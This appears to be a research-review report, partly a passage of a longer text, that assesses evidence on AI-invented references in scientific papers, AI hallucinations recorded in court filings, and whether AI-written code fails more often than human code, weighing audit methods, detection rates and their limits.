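*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a higher figure for leading conferences on machine learning and security. Their program, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several databases and runs a web search for those it cannot resolve. They count non-existent works and substantially wrong author lists, but ignore ordinary discrepancies in dates or venues. Usually less than 1% of references fail, but in 2025 about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and USENIX Security had at least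 two references that were probably invented. Some of these papers had won awards.

A low rate of false alarms could produce much of that result. Suppose RefChecker wrongly flagged 0.7% of genuine references at random. Among papers with 50 references each, 4.9%, or about one in twenty, would then have at least two false flags. But random errors would leave only about three papers in 100,000 with five or more flags, and Russinovich and colleagues found a group of papers with that many. Those papers must contain either invented references or reference lists that RefChecker misread.

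Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker on 104 references from three documents. It caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones (51%). The false-alarm rate in the conference audit must have been far lower, since fewer than 1% of references usually failed there. The test probably counted milder warnings that Russinovich and colleagues' definition excludes. Even so, it shows that a person needs to check RefChecker's output.

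Another count for NeurIPS 2025 is much lower. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report at least 100 confirmed invented references in 4,841 papers. If the total is 100, at most 50 papers, or about 1%, could contain two or more, compared with Russinovich and colleagues' 5%. GPTZero sells a tool for finding invented references, so it has an interest in finding many. Even so, its figure is lower, which suggests that wrong author lists, false alarms or both account for a good part of the difference.

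### An audit that corrected itself

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how badly an unchecked program can mislead. Its first version, in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. After a reader asked about the figures, İlter repeated the audit, taking the references from the papers' source files instead of PDFs. The rate fell to 0.14%, or 13 invented references out of 9,012.

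The original program lost the spaces between words when it read the PDFs, so it joined identifiers to the text after them and then reported that the identifiers did not exist. It also treated fragments of tables as references. None of the 939 references it labeled phantoms was invented. Nine of the 13 invented references were in papers from which it had extracted no references.

İlter's corrected rate is also less certain than its margin of error (0.08% to 0.25%) suggests, because 11 of the 13 invented references are in two papers. Without those two papers, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

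The table puts the audits side by side. The last column converts their results to a common unit where possible.

| Audit | What counts as invented | Check by people | Papers affected | Inventions per 10,000 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, four archives | Excess of titles not found, compared with before ChatGPT | 100 unmatched references per archive | Up by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive | 21–191 (August 2025) |
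| Topaz and colleagues, PubMed Central | Title not found, although the reference has a PubMed identifier | Sample of 500 | 0.36% (early 2026) | 1.4 (early 2026) |
| Xu and colleagues, eight computer science conferences | Untraceable work or severely wrong details | All 2,530 flagged references | 1.61% (2025) | 3.4 (2020–2025) |
| Russinovich and colleagues, four conferences | Non-existent work or substantially wrong authors | Automated checks and web search | About 5% with at least two (NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025) | Usually under 100 |
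| Sakai and colleagues, six language technology conferences | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | All 2,950 flagged papers | 2.59% (2025) | At least 6 (2025) |
| Denny and colleagues, computing education | No valid record and demonstrably false details | All 464 candidates | 2.3% (largest conference, 2026) | 2.6 (2021–2026) |
| İlter, 50 surveys about LLMs | No such work, often a mixture of real ones | All 326 unresolved references, with AI help | 8% | 14 (2025–2026) |

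The hand-checked counts are mostly minimums, because people checked only the references a program had flagged, and the programs covered only some references. Zhao and colleagues' method avoids this limit but relies on a baseline. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that roughly one to four references per thousand were invented in new papers in late 2025, with SSRN well above that range.

If each affected paper had two invented references, about the average in Denny and colleagues' audit, the 146,932 estimated for 2025 would be spread over about 73,000 papers. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, an analysis for *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill likewise suggest that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI.

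### Copied inventions

Some works appear in Google Scholar only because other papers list them as references. Zhao and colleagues accept such a work as real if at least three records mention it or at least three papers cite it. This rule, their most consequential, keeps genuine but obscure works from being counted as invented, but it also means the audit counts an invented reference as real once enough papers have copied it.

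The same faulty reference can appear in several papers. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a jailbreaking paper that doesn't exist, "Distraction-based attack prompts", and they name two papers that cite it. Xu and colleagues found the same invalid reference in up to 16 papers. Zhao and colleagues report a steep rise since 2024 in works that exist only as citations.

The rule therefore makes their estimate too low, and the error grows as invented references spread. They tried other thresholds and saw the same upward trend, but every alternative was more lenient than the original. To measure the underestimate, they would need to require more mentions or check by hand a sample of the works the rule let through.

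Sakai and colleagues argue that an invented reference alone should not lead to a penalty, because authors can copy one from Google Scholar without using a chatbot.

### Real titles with the wrong authors

Many invented references are partly real. Of Denny and colleagues' 30 cases, 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least one false author each. One reference credited a real 2023 paper about AI code generation to three prominent researchers who had not written it. Zhao and colleagues compare only titles, so they would count all 17 as genuine.

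That mixture is probably not typical. If it were, their estimate would miss more than half of all inventions. Denny and colleagues searched thoroughly for wrong authors on real papers but followed up few of the titles they could not match, so their sample over-represents the hybrids. Most of İlter's cases had altered titles. One reference gave the correct arXiv identifier of a real paper, "Self-Refine", so a program that checked only whether the identifier existed would have accepted it, even though the reference listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title.

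Russinovich and colleagues count references with wrong authors, which catches the hybrids but risks blaming AI for human errors. Denny and colleagues found 225 references to real papers with errors in the author list, most often a missing name, and at most 17 of them met the standard for an invention. Databases also introduce errors. İlter found a *Nature* article credited to "Jo, A.", apparently because a program mistook part of the illustrator's name, Pawel Jońca, for the author's. Russinovich and colleagues require a "substantial" mismatch, which should exclude most missing names, but the result depends on how large a mismatch they consider substantial.

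### Real papers that don't support the claim

All of these audits test whether a cited work exists, not whether it is relevant. If an author asks a chatbot for a source and cites the real paper it provides, none of the audits could detect that the paper addresses a different question.

Zhao and colleagues have indirect evidence that AI also influences the choice of real references. They took papers with invented references and compared the genuine references in them with the reference lists of similar papers. The genuine references favoured prolific and highly cited authors, as the invented ones did. Another explanation is that authors who don't check their references may cite famous names more often. But if a chatbot supplied the invented references in a paper, it probably supplied some of the real ones too, and nobody has measured how many of those fit the sentences that cite them.

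## What do court records show about AI errors in legal filings?

The main evidence of AI errors in court filings is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of judges' decisions. Auditors of scientific papers, by contrast, can run the same search over every reference in an archive. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he had found little data on how often AI invents legal material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Charlotin doesn't think that is a lot, "all things considered".

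### What gets a case into the database

Charlotin counts a decision if the court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material made up by generative AI, and discussed this in more than a passing reference. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. Each decision adds one entry no matter how many invented cases a brief contains, so a lawsuit with two such decisions can add two.

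For each entry he records the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the outcome and any fine. He sorts the errors into fabricated sources, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 entries at the time, or 42%, involved a real source cited for something it does not support. People often made that error before LLMs, so attributing it to AI in those entries depends on the court's other findings.

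Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted the US entries. About three in five involve *pro se litigants*, people who go to court without a lawyer.

| Entries | Number | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 2,334 | November 23, 2026 |
| Decisions from before 2026 | 944 | |
| First quarter of 2026 | 462 | |
| Second quarter | 435 | |
| Third quarter | 376 | |
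| Fourth quarter so far | 117 | |
| United States | 1,492 | October 12, 2026 |
| US, pro se litigants | 885 | |
| US, lawyers | 587 | |
| US, lawyers, by year from 2023 to 2026 | 4, 14, 207, 361 | |

The database has little information about particular AI products. Only 117 of the 587 US entries for lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, but that may be because lawyers use ChatGPT more than other tools.

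Coverage is best for the US because American courts publish more than most, but even US counts differ between lists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares Charlotin's US total in early June with the number of decisions that two commercial research services, Lexis and Westlaw, had marked with a warning about fake citations.

| | Federal courts | State courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
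| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are within about 12% of one another, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. The state counts are therefore probably much less complete than the federal ones. Matching the three lists case by case would show how many decisions each one misses, and the overlap would give a rough estimate of how many are missing from all three.

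### From an invented citation to an entry

If a lawyer pastes a chatbot's invented case into a brief but catches the mistake before filing, the error leaves no trace in court records. If the lawyer misses it, the opposing lawyer may catch it, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*. But some opponents have no lawyer. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a federal judge in Connecticut fined a lawyer $500 for citing three fabricated cases and noted that the opponent, a pro se litigant, was in no position to spot them. The court had to investigate the citations itself. Even an opponent who notices an error may say nothing, for instance because the two sides are about to settle.

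Judges and their clerks can also miss fabricated material. Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes a Georgia divorce case in which one side's lawyer drafted an order with bogus citations and the trial court adopted it. Judges sometimes introduce errors themselves. In November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order containing two false quotations, and Charlotin lists the judge as the party who used AI.

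For an error to be counted, a judge who notices it has to write about it. Many judges can instead ignore the citation, raise it at a hearing or reject the brief on other grounds. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court warned the plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained any invented material. Charlotin's citation checker later found at least two hallucinations in the brief. Finally, Charlotin has to find the decision, which he does through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

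The losses at each stage compound. If opponents or judges notice half of the filings with invented citations, judges discuss half of those in a written decision, and Charlotin finds 80% of the decisions, then one affected filing in five leads to an entry. If the three shares are 20%, 20% and 50%, one in fifty does. These shares are hypothetical, because nobody has measured any of them.

The database can also include errors that AI did not make. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, the insurer's lawyers blamed wrong citations on typing errors and poor eyesight. The court called that explanation "simply not credible" because entire names, dates and courts were wrong. It later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person, not AI, had made the errors, but the case is still in the database. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, similarly warns that an entry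 in a separate British list does not establish that anyone used AI. Such cases are probably a small minority, and they distort the total far less than the errors that never reach a written decision.

### Which lawyers appear

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined the 114 US cases involving lawyers that were in the database on October 9, 2025. She read the court orders, identified the firms, and looked up how many lawyers each had. Of 129 firms and government offices, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The rest were matters, such as bankruptcies, that fit neither label.

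She suggests that lawyers in small practices have heavy caseloads and little support, which makes AI tools attractive and careful checking difficult. That may be right, but we can't tell from her figures without knowing what share of all filings come from small firms. If 90% of the firms that file briefs had 25 lawyers or fewer, her result would be exactly what we would expect by chance. Large firms may also be better at withdrawing an error before a judge writes about it.

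The cases are not all independent. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days. Pfefferkorn left out 160 US cases involving pro se litigants, which made up 58% of the included and excluded cases combined. A year later the US total was more than five times as large, but the pro se share was almost unchanged.

### How many cases involve AI?

To turn the count into a rate, researchers need to know how many filings had help from AI. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) provides the best available evidence for federal courts, using records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits and mass litigation. The share of cases with a pro se litigant was about 11% from fiscal 2005 to 2022 and 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210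 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly flat.

The pattern is consistent with AI making it easier to start a lawsuit. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers rather than defendants without them. It was concentrated in types of case where self-representation was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and almost absent from types such as patent disputes. In all but six states, the 2025 count exceeded the highest annual count from before 2023.

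Shah and Levy also looked for AI text directly by running the detector Pangram on 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit), 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026.

| Year of complaint | Flagged as containing AI text |
|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 (0.1%) |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 (1.0%) |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 (10.5%) |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 (18.0%) |

With a sample of 200 complaints, the margin of error puts the last figure between about 13% and 24%. The sample comes from a public archive that lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents to, so it underrepresents pro se complaints. If pro se litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

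Shah and Levy call their paper "necessarily descriptive". Everyone gained access to each LLM at the same time, so they have no group without access for comparison and can only use the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without AI. They say that the rise is hard to explain without generative AI, but that they do not identify a causal effect of GPT-4. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they call the increase "technology-driven".

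Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the original paper overlooks other causes. Federal filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew and fewer people could afford lawyers. In 2025 the government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

Both causes may have contributed, but neither explains the whole pattern. People who fall behind on debts usually come to court as defendants, but the number of cases with only a pro se defendant fell. The pro se share had already risen by three percentage points in fiscal 2024, before the cuts in enforcement. The response's stronger argument is its claim that the pro se share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. Shah and Levy describe the share as stable through that recession. If the share did rise four points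 without AI, a later rise of almost six is less remarkable than they suggest.

The response also objects that Pangram is a black box, that its published benchmark contained no legal text, and that detectors can wrongly flag people writing in a second language. The 800 older complaints largely resolve the concern about false positives on legal text. They are weaker evidence for filings by pro se litigants, because the sample includes few of them, and they don't measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

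Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) lends some support to both sides. Its researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. The finding covers civil suits other than debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). But depending on its settings, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, reasoning that AI must have helped write them. That assumption is reasonable for most entries, though Gittemeier shows that it can be wrong. Calibrating on these filings may also tune the detectors to careless AI use, since careful users seldom end up in the database.

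### Dividing the entries by the AI-assisted cases

These sources make it possible to attempt a rate for federal courts. The number of entries depends on four things:

entries = cases × share with AI assistance × share of those with an AI error × share of errors recorded

Dividing the entries by the other three terms gives the share of AI-assisted cases with an error.

Charlotin lists 1,273 entries for the first nine months of 2026. About 68% of his entries are from the United States, and about 68% of those are from federal courts. That gives roughly 590 federal entries in nine months, or 800 a year. Some concern criminal, bankruptcy or prisoners' cases, which Shah and Levy's figures leave out, so the comparable number might be as low as 500. The 41,490 pro se cases in fiscal 2025 were 16.8% of the total, which implies about 247,000 cases. The entries and the cases cover slightly different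 periods, but this matters little next to the other uncertainties.

| | Simple division | Low answer | High answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civil entries per year | 800 | 500 | 800 |
| Share of cases with AI assistance | 18% | 70% | 13% |
| AI-assisted cases | 44,000 | 173,000 | 32,000 |
| Share of errors recorded | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Cases with an AI error | 800 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| **Share of AI-assisted cases with an error** | **1.8%** | **0.6%** | **50%** |

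The simple division assumes that the detector's 18% is correct and that every error reaches the database. The low estimate allows for AI use that the detector misses. A lawyer may write a complaint without AI, then ask a chatbot for cases months later when the other side moves to dismiss, and the other side can use one too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report in which most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, so AI use in 70% of cases is conceivable. The high estimate uses the bottom of the detector's margin of error and assumes that 19 in 20 errors go unrecorded.

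The high estimate is more than 80 times the low one. Most of that gap comes from the share of errors assumed to be recorded, for which 5% and 50% are both guesses. A fairly small study, such as a thorough check of 300 random federal civil cases, could narrow the range. The high estimate implies AI errors in about one in 15 cases, so the check would find about 19 cases with errors, compared with about one under the low estimate.

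Some comparisons can be made without knowing how many people used AI. There is roughly one entry a year for every 300 federal civil cases, whether or not anyone used AI in them. Of the US entries involving either pro se litigants or lawyers, 60% involve pro se litigants, but only 16.8% of federal cases have a pro se litigant. Entries per case are therefore about seven times as common for pro se litigants as for lawyers in the other cases. The true ratio may be smaller, because the entries include state courts, where more people represent themselves, and because judges give pro se filings extra scrutiny. The ratio also can't be used to tell whether pro se litigants use AI more often or check it less.

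### More errors, more AI use or more vigilant judges?

US entries for lawyers rose about fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. The share of complaints with AI text tripled over that period, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides hardly changed. If lawyers' use of AI grew at the same rate as that share, the product of the other two terms in the equation, errors per AI-assisted case and the share of errors recorded, rose about fivefold.

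Judges and opponents probably became more alert, and Charlotin's collection probably became more complete, since he started it in April 2025 and had to look for the 2024 decisions after the fact. AI tools are unlikely to have become five times as error-prone in a year. But the threefold rise in AI text is based on seven complaints in one year and 21 in the next, and lawyers' use of AI for legal research may have grown faster than their use of it to write complaints.

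At the pace up to October 12, US entries for lawyers would reach about 460 in 2026, 2.2 times the 2025 figure. The share of complaints with AI text rose by a factor of 1.7, so wider use of AI could account for most of the growth in entries.

Within 2026, however, the worldwide count fell from quarter to quarter, and the fourth quarter was on course for about 200 entries. Part of this decline comes from delays in adding decisions to the count. On April 3, OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) put Charlotin's total at more than 1,200. He now has 1,406 decisions dated up to the end of March, so he must have added as many as 200 of them later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

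Counting entries by the day Charlotin added them avoids this problem. He added about five a day from early April to mid-October, and between three and four a day from then until November 23. The slowdown seems real but smaller than the quarterly figures suggest, unless he spent less time searching.

Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. But lawyers may also be checking more carefully, judges may have tired of writing about fake citations, or AI errors may have become harder to notice. Demir doubts that newer models have solved the problem, citing a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. The newest model Demir mentions from that test is GPT-5.1, though, so the test is weak evidence about the models lawyers were using in late 2026.

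To separate the explanations, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from each year and count the errors per filing. They could estimate how many filings were written with AI by using a calibrated detector or, better, by confidentially surveying the people who wrote them. The share of errors that a judge or opponent had mentioned on the docket would measure how vigilant courts and opponents were. If that share rose while errors per filing stayed level, an increase in entries would reflect better detection.

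The Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind the court archive CourtListener, offers free tools for checking citations against court records, according to Hicks. Researchers would still have to check any unmatched citations by hand, because CourtListener lacks some real cases. They would also need large samples. If 1% of filings contained an invented case, a sample of 2,000 filings a year would include about 20 of them. That would be enough to detect a doubling from one year to the next, but not a 25% increase.

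### How a court used the count

Judges have started to cite Charlotin's figures. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 18, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over AI errors in a filing and wrote that Charlotin "has identified 239 cases of hallucination by lawyers in the United States". By October, Vaquill counted 587 US entries for lawyers, though the two counts may use slightly different definitions.

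A count of cases is good evidence that the problem keeps recurring. After 239 cases, a lawyer can hardly claim that nobody could have known chatbots invent court decisions, however many filings used AI. But the count can't show whether such errors are common among lawyers who use AI, or whether a new rule would prevent them. The Fifth Circuit had considered requiring lawyers to certify how they used AI, and decided against it. To judge whether such a rule works, researchers would have to compare error rates in courts with and without one. They would need to check filings rather than count decisions, because the rule might also make judges more watchful and so more likely to catch errors.

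The penalty in Fletcher depended partly on the lawyer's candor, not just on the number of errors. The court wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. She had named the research services Casetext and vLex among her sources, but the court did not establish which source produced the errors, so even in this closely examined case they can't be attributed to a particular model.

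Most of the database's US entries concern people without a lawyer, and many record only a warning. Just 116 of the 587 entries for US lawyers record a professional sanction. Readers can easily misread the total, as in Vaquill's example of a manager who thinks the database lists more than 2,000 sanctions against lawyers.

Citing the database in a judgment may also increase the count, because lawyers and judges who read Fletcher have a reason to look up unfamiliar cases.

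## Does code written with AI fail more often than code written by people?

The best comparisons so far do not show that AI-written code fails more often than human code. In public projects, code labelled as AI-written triggers fewer warnings from automatic checkers than similar human code, and programmers undo the work of two of the three coding agents studied less often than they undo human work. But people edit AI code more than human code in the following months, and most of the evidence concerns code that someone had already accepted. The answer depends partly on whether a failure means a checker warning, a later repair or a security hole.

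### Warnings from automatic checkers

A static analyser is a program that reads code without running it and flags patterns that tend to cause trouble. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used three of them on 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects. Every commit contained a visible trace of one of five AI tools, and every project had at least 100 stars.

Old flaws in a project could make any new commit look bad, so the researchers analysed each changed file as it stood before and after the commit. They matched the two lists of warnings by rule, message and approximate line number, because lines added above an old warning change its line number. They attributed a warning to the commit only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed.

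Of the 484,366 issues found, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% were security issues. In one correctness issue, GitHub Copilot replaced a number in Intel's librealsense project with a named constant but never defined the constant, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

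Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, but those commits introduced an average of 17.5 each. Correctness issues appeared in 0.5% of commits and security issues in 1.7%.

| Tool | Commits with at least one issue | Issues per commit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14.8% | 1.39 |
| Claude | 11.5% | 1.95 |
| Cursor | 10.9% | 1.59 |
| Devin | 9.4% | 0.89 |
| GitHub Copilot | 7.5% | 1.30 |

Gemini has the highest share of commits with an issue, and Claude has the highest average number of issues. Liu and colleagues warn that the differences may come from how people use the tools. The five percentages imply an overall share of 9.9%, not 9.1%, so at least one figure must be slightly wrong.

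Two of the researchers checked 99 reported issues by hand and judged 85.9% of them real. They also report that the method missed none, but they checked only issues that the analysers had flagged, so they could not have found any that were missed.

Of the issues that the researchers could trace to the latest version of each project, 22.7% were still there. Programmers did not necessarily fix the rest, because an issue also counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the file for another reason. The researchers searched every branch of each project, so some of the faulty code may never have reached the main version.

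Issues more than nine months old had survived about as often (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). Most issues therefore seem to disappear quickly or not at all, since a smaller share of the old ones should remain if programmers were steadily working through the backlog. However, the older commits may also differ in other ways.

AI commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, which left the projects with very slightly fewer overall. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

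The study has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether AI code is worse than human code or whether 9.1% is high. Liu and colleagues left one out on purpose because commits that look human may contain AI code that left no trace. But that hidden code would only have made a real difference look smaller, so an imperfect comparison would still have helped.

Analysers also miss mistakes that are visible only to someone who knows what the code is for. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) collected problems that programmers blame on AI. They examined 914 commits whose messages matched a search for phrases such as "corrects silly mistake by GPT-4", along with 299 shared ChatGPT conversations in which the model appeared to apologise for an error. They also interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. They listed 87 types of problem, 50 of which are missing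 from earlier classifications, which mostly came from test exercises. One example is a software test that expects the wrong answer. The list has no denominator, so reviewers can use it to decide what to look for but not to estimate how often problems occur.

### The same warnings in matched human code

Mao and colleagues used a human comparison group. They ran the analyser CodeQL on 36,855 functions and other fragments and 7,471 whole files, all attributed to AI in comments. They also ran it on matched human code from earlier in the same projects.

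The AI code triggered 10.04 warnings per 1,000 lines, 26% fewer than the human code's 13.56. But about half of the warnings concerned unused or ineffective code, which was more common in the human group. Without those warnings, the rates would be roughly 5.6 and 6.6, a gap of 16%. The rates of high-risk warnings were practically equal, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for the AI code and 0.520 for the human code.

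The results also vary by programming language. AI code had more high-risk warnings than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, but fewer in C++, Java and Python. A study with more C and less Python could therefore have reached the opposite overall result, even with the same results within each language.

This comparison is better evidence than a count of AI warnings alone. Its main weakness is that the human code is older. If a project adopted stricter checks before its programmers started using AI, the AI code would benefit from them.

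Mao and colleagues also compared the structure of the code, such as its length and how deeply it nests conditions. They found mostly tiny differences, smaller than those in laboratory studies, and suggest that programmers revise AI code until it fits the surrounding project. If so, the warnings measure the combined work of the model and the programmer.

### Reverts and bug-fix labels

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Khosravani and Mockus compared how often commits by three coding agents and human commits in the same projects were reverted. They also searched commit messages for words that indicate a bug fix.

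| | Claude Code | OpenHands | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's commits later reverted | 1.1% | 1.38% | 0.17% |
| Human commits later reverted | 1.6% | 1.03% | 0.90% |
| Agent's commits labelled as bug fixes | 55.4% | 48.2% | 37.6% |
| Human commits labelled as bug fixes | 41.8% | 35.9% | 30.0% |

People reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones and Aider's 82% less often, but OpenHands' commits 34% more often. A low revert rate is only mild evidence of good code. Someone may revert a commit because the code is faulty or because the team has changed its mind about a feature. Many faulty commits never lead to a revert, because a programmer can correct the bad line and keep the rest, and reverting gets harder once newer code depends on the old change.

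The agents' higher share of bug fixes mainly reflects the work people give them, so it is weak evidence that their code fails more often. A commit labelled "fix" usually repairs something, but a person, another tool or the agent itself may have introduced the fault earlier. The label is fairly reliable. In a check of 288 commits, 91% of those that the keywords picked out were real bug fixes, and the keywords found 82% of all the real ones.

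Khosravani and Mockus also found that in 18 of 20 projects, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits after Claude Code arrived, with a median rise of 9.9 percentage points. That could mean that Claude Code created more bugs or that programmers used it to clear up old ones, and the keywords don't show which.

### Edits in the following months

Most repairs are made as ordinary edits, so Mao and colleagues tracked changes to AI-written and human-written code for 90 days after each commit. After a week, the two differed little. After 30 and 90 days, the AI code had received more edits by more people and was slightly more likely to have had a later commit labelled as a fix. The averages were low, so a minority of heavily edited cases probably accounts for much of the difference.

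The way the researchers chose the human code may explain part of this. They took it from "stable" periods, when the project's size was hardly changing, but placed no such condition on the AI code. Code from a quiet period should attract fewer edits whoever wrote it. The researchers could remove this bias by using only AI code from stable periods too.

Other studies have similar findings, though. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an analysis of about 110,000 pull requests by Popescu and colleagues, who found that projects kept less of the code written by agents than of the code written by people, and rewrote more of it. Liu and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of 807 projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor. Compared with changes in other projects, adoption temporarily increased speed and made the code more complex in the long term. Complex code is harder to change safely, but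 it is not necessarily faulty.

### Tracing bugs back to the commit that caused them

Researchers can also work backwards from a bug fix. They take the lines the fix changed, find the earlier commit that last touched those lines, and treat that commit as the source of the bug. This method is called SZZ, after the initials of its inventors.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues applied SZZ to 2,275 accepted pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people, drawn from the same Python projects and the same periods. They divided the time each project used agents into four equal parts. In all four, the share of pull requests containing a commit that SZZ flagged as introducing a bug was lower for agents than for people. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was very small.

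The method makes many mistakes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a test by Rosa and colleagues in which the same software found 67% of the commits that had caused a bug, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had caused one. Such errors can hide a real difference. Suppose that 6% of agents' pull requests and 4% of people's introduce a bug, and that the software wrongly flags the same share of each group's pull requests. With the accuracy from that test, it would flag about 9.3% of the agents' pull requests and 7.9% of people's. The agents' true rate would be 50% higher than people's but would look only 17% higher, and a comparison of this size would usually find no significant difference. The result is therefore evidence against a large disadvantage for agents, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

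The share of agents' pull requests with a blamed commit also fell over time, mostly between the second and third parts. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers had learned what to expect or that the agents had improved. But the share would likely have fallen somewhat even if nothing had improved, because the researchers stopped collecting data on November 20, 2025, which left less time for bugs in the later pull requests to be found.

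Khosravani and Mockus tried a cruder version on a much larger scale. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether the previous commit to the same file came from an AI agent. Depending on the agent, this happened only 33% to 56% as often as expected from its share of commits. They call this their weakest evidence because the archive was missing 15% to 46% of recent commits, which may include the true previous commit.

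The count also leaves out repairs made by the agents, so a bug that Claude Code both wrote and fixed isn't counted. More than half of Claude Code's commits are labeled as bug fixes, so the omission could be large.

### Known vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. One found in published software often receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists the CVEs for flaws that came from AI-written code. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI write software with little human checking.

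The team starts from a published security advisory and finds the change that fixed the flaw. It then traces the faulty code back to the commit that introduced it, looks for an AI tool's signature there, and has an LLM check the case. For the period from May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026, the team found 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities in 46,831 advisories and lists 43 as critical or high severity.

One of the flaws was in OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can receive messages through chat services. It was supposed to accept commands only from people on an approved list of user IDs, but it also checked the list against the sender's display name, which senders can change. An attacker could give it commands by using an approved person's ID as a display name. The radar attributes the faulty code to Claude Code.

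The count of 78 is probably much too low. Only 24% of the advisories, about 11,200, came with a fix, and the search can't trace a flaw without one. If AI caused the same share of the other flaws, the total would be about 325. The search also misses AI code without a signature.

The team has guessed that the true number is five to ten times higher, and gives OpenClaw as its example. Five of the ten newest entries that Georgia Tech SSLab listed in March were flaws in OpenClaw, all attributed to Claude Code. The list would omit any AI-written flaws in OpenClaw commits that have no signature. The guess is plausible, since missing fixes alone could account for a factor of four, but a project with so many AI-linked flaws may not be typical. Some attributions may also be wrong, because tracing a flaw to its origin is error-prone, and the team warns of mistakes.

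Even a complete list would not give a failure rate. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the advisories with a fix, but this doesn't show that AI code is very safe, because a flaw can go unnoticed for years and many of the advisories must concern code from before coding agents existed. To compare AI with people, researchers would have to take AI and human commits from the same month and count how many of each led to a known vulnerability within, say, two years. That isn't possible yet for most agent-written code, which is less than two years old.

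The radar is also a poor basis for ranking tools. Claude Code accounts for eight of the ten newest entries, but it signs its commits by default and programmers use it heavily.

### Do the same insecure patterns recur?

If many programmers ask the same model for the same kind of code, they might all receive the same flaw. A model that generates insecure password storage could therefore damage thousands of projects, while a person who makes the same mistake damages a few. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues report that nearly identical insecure templates, which they call "AI-induced vulnerabilities", recur across unrelated projects.

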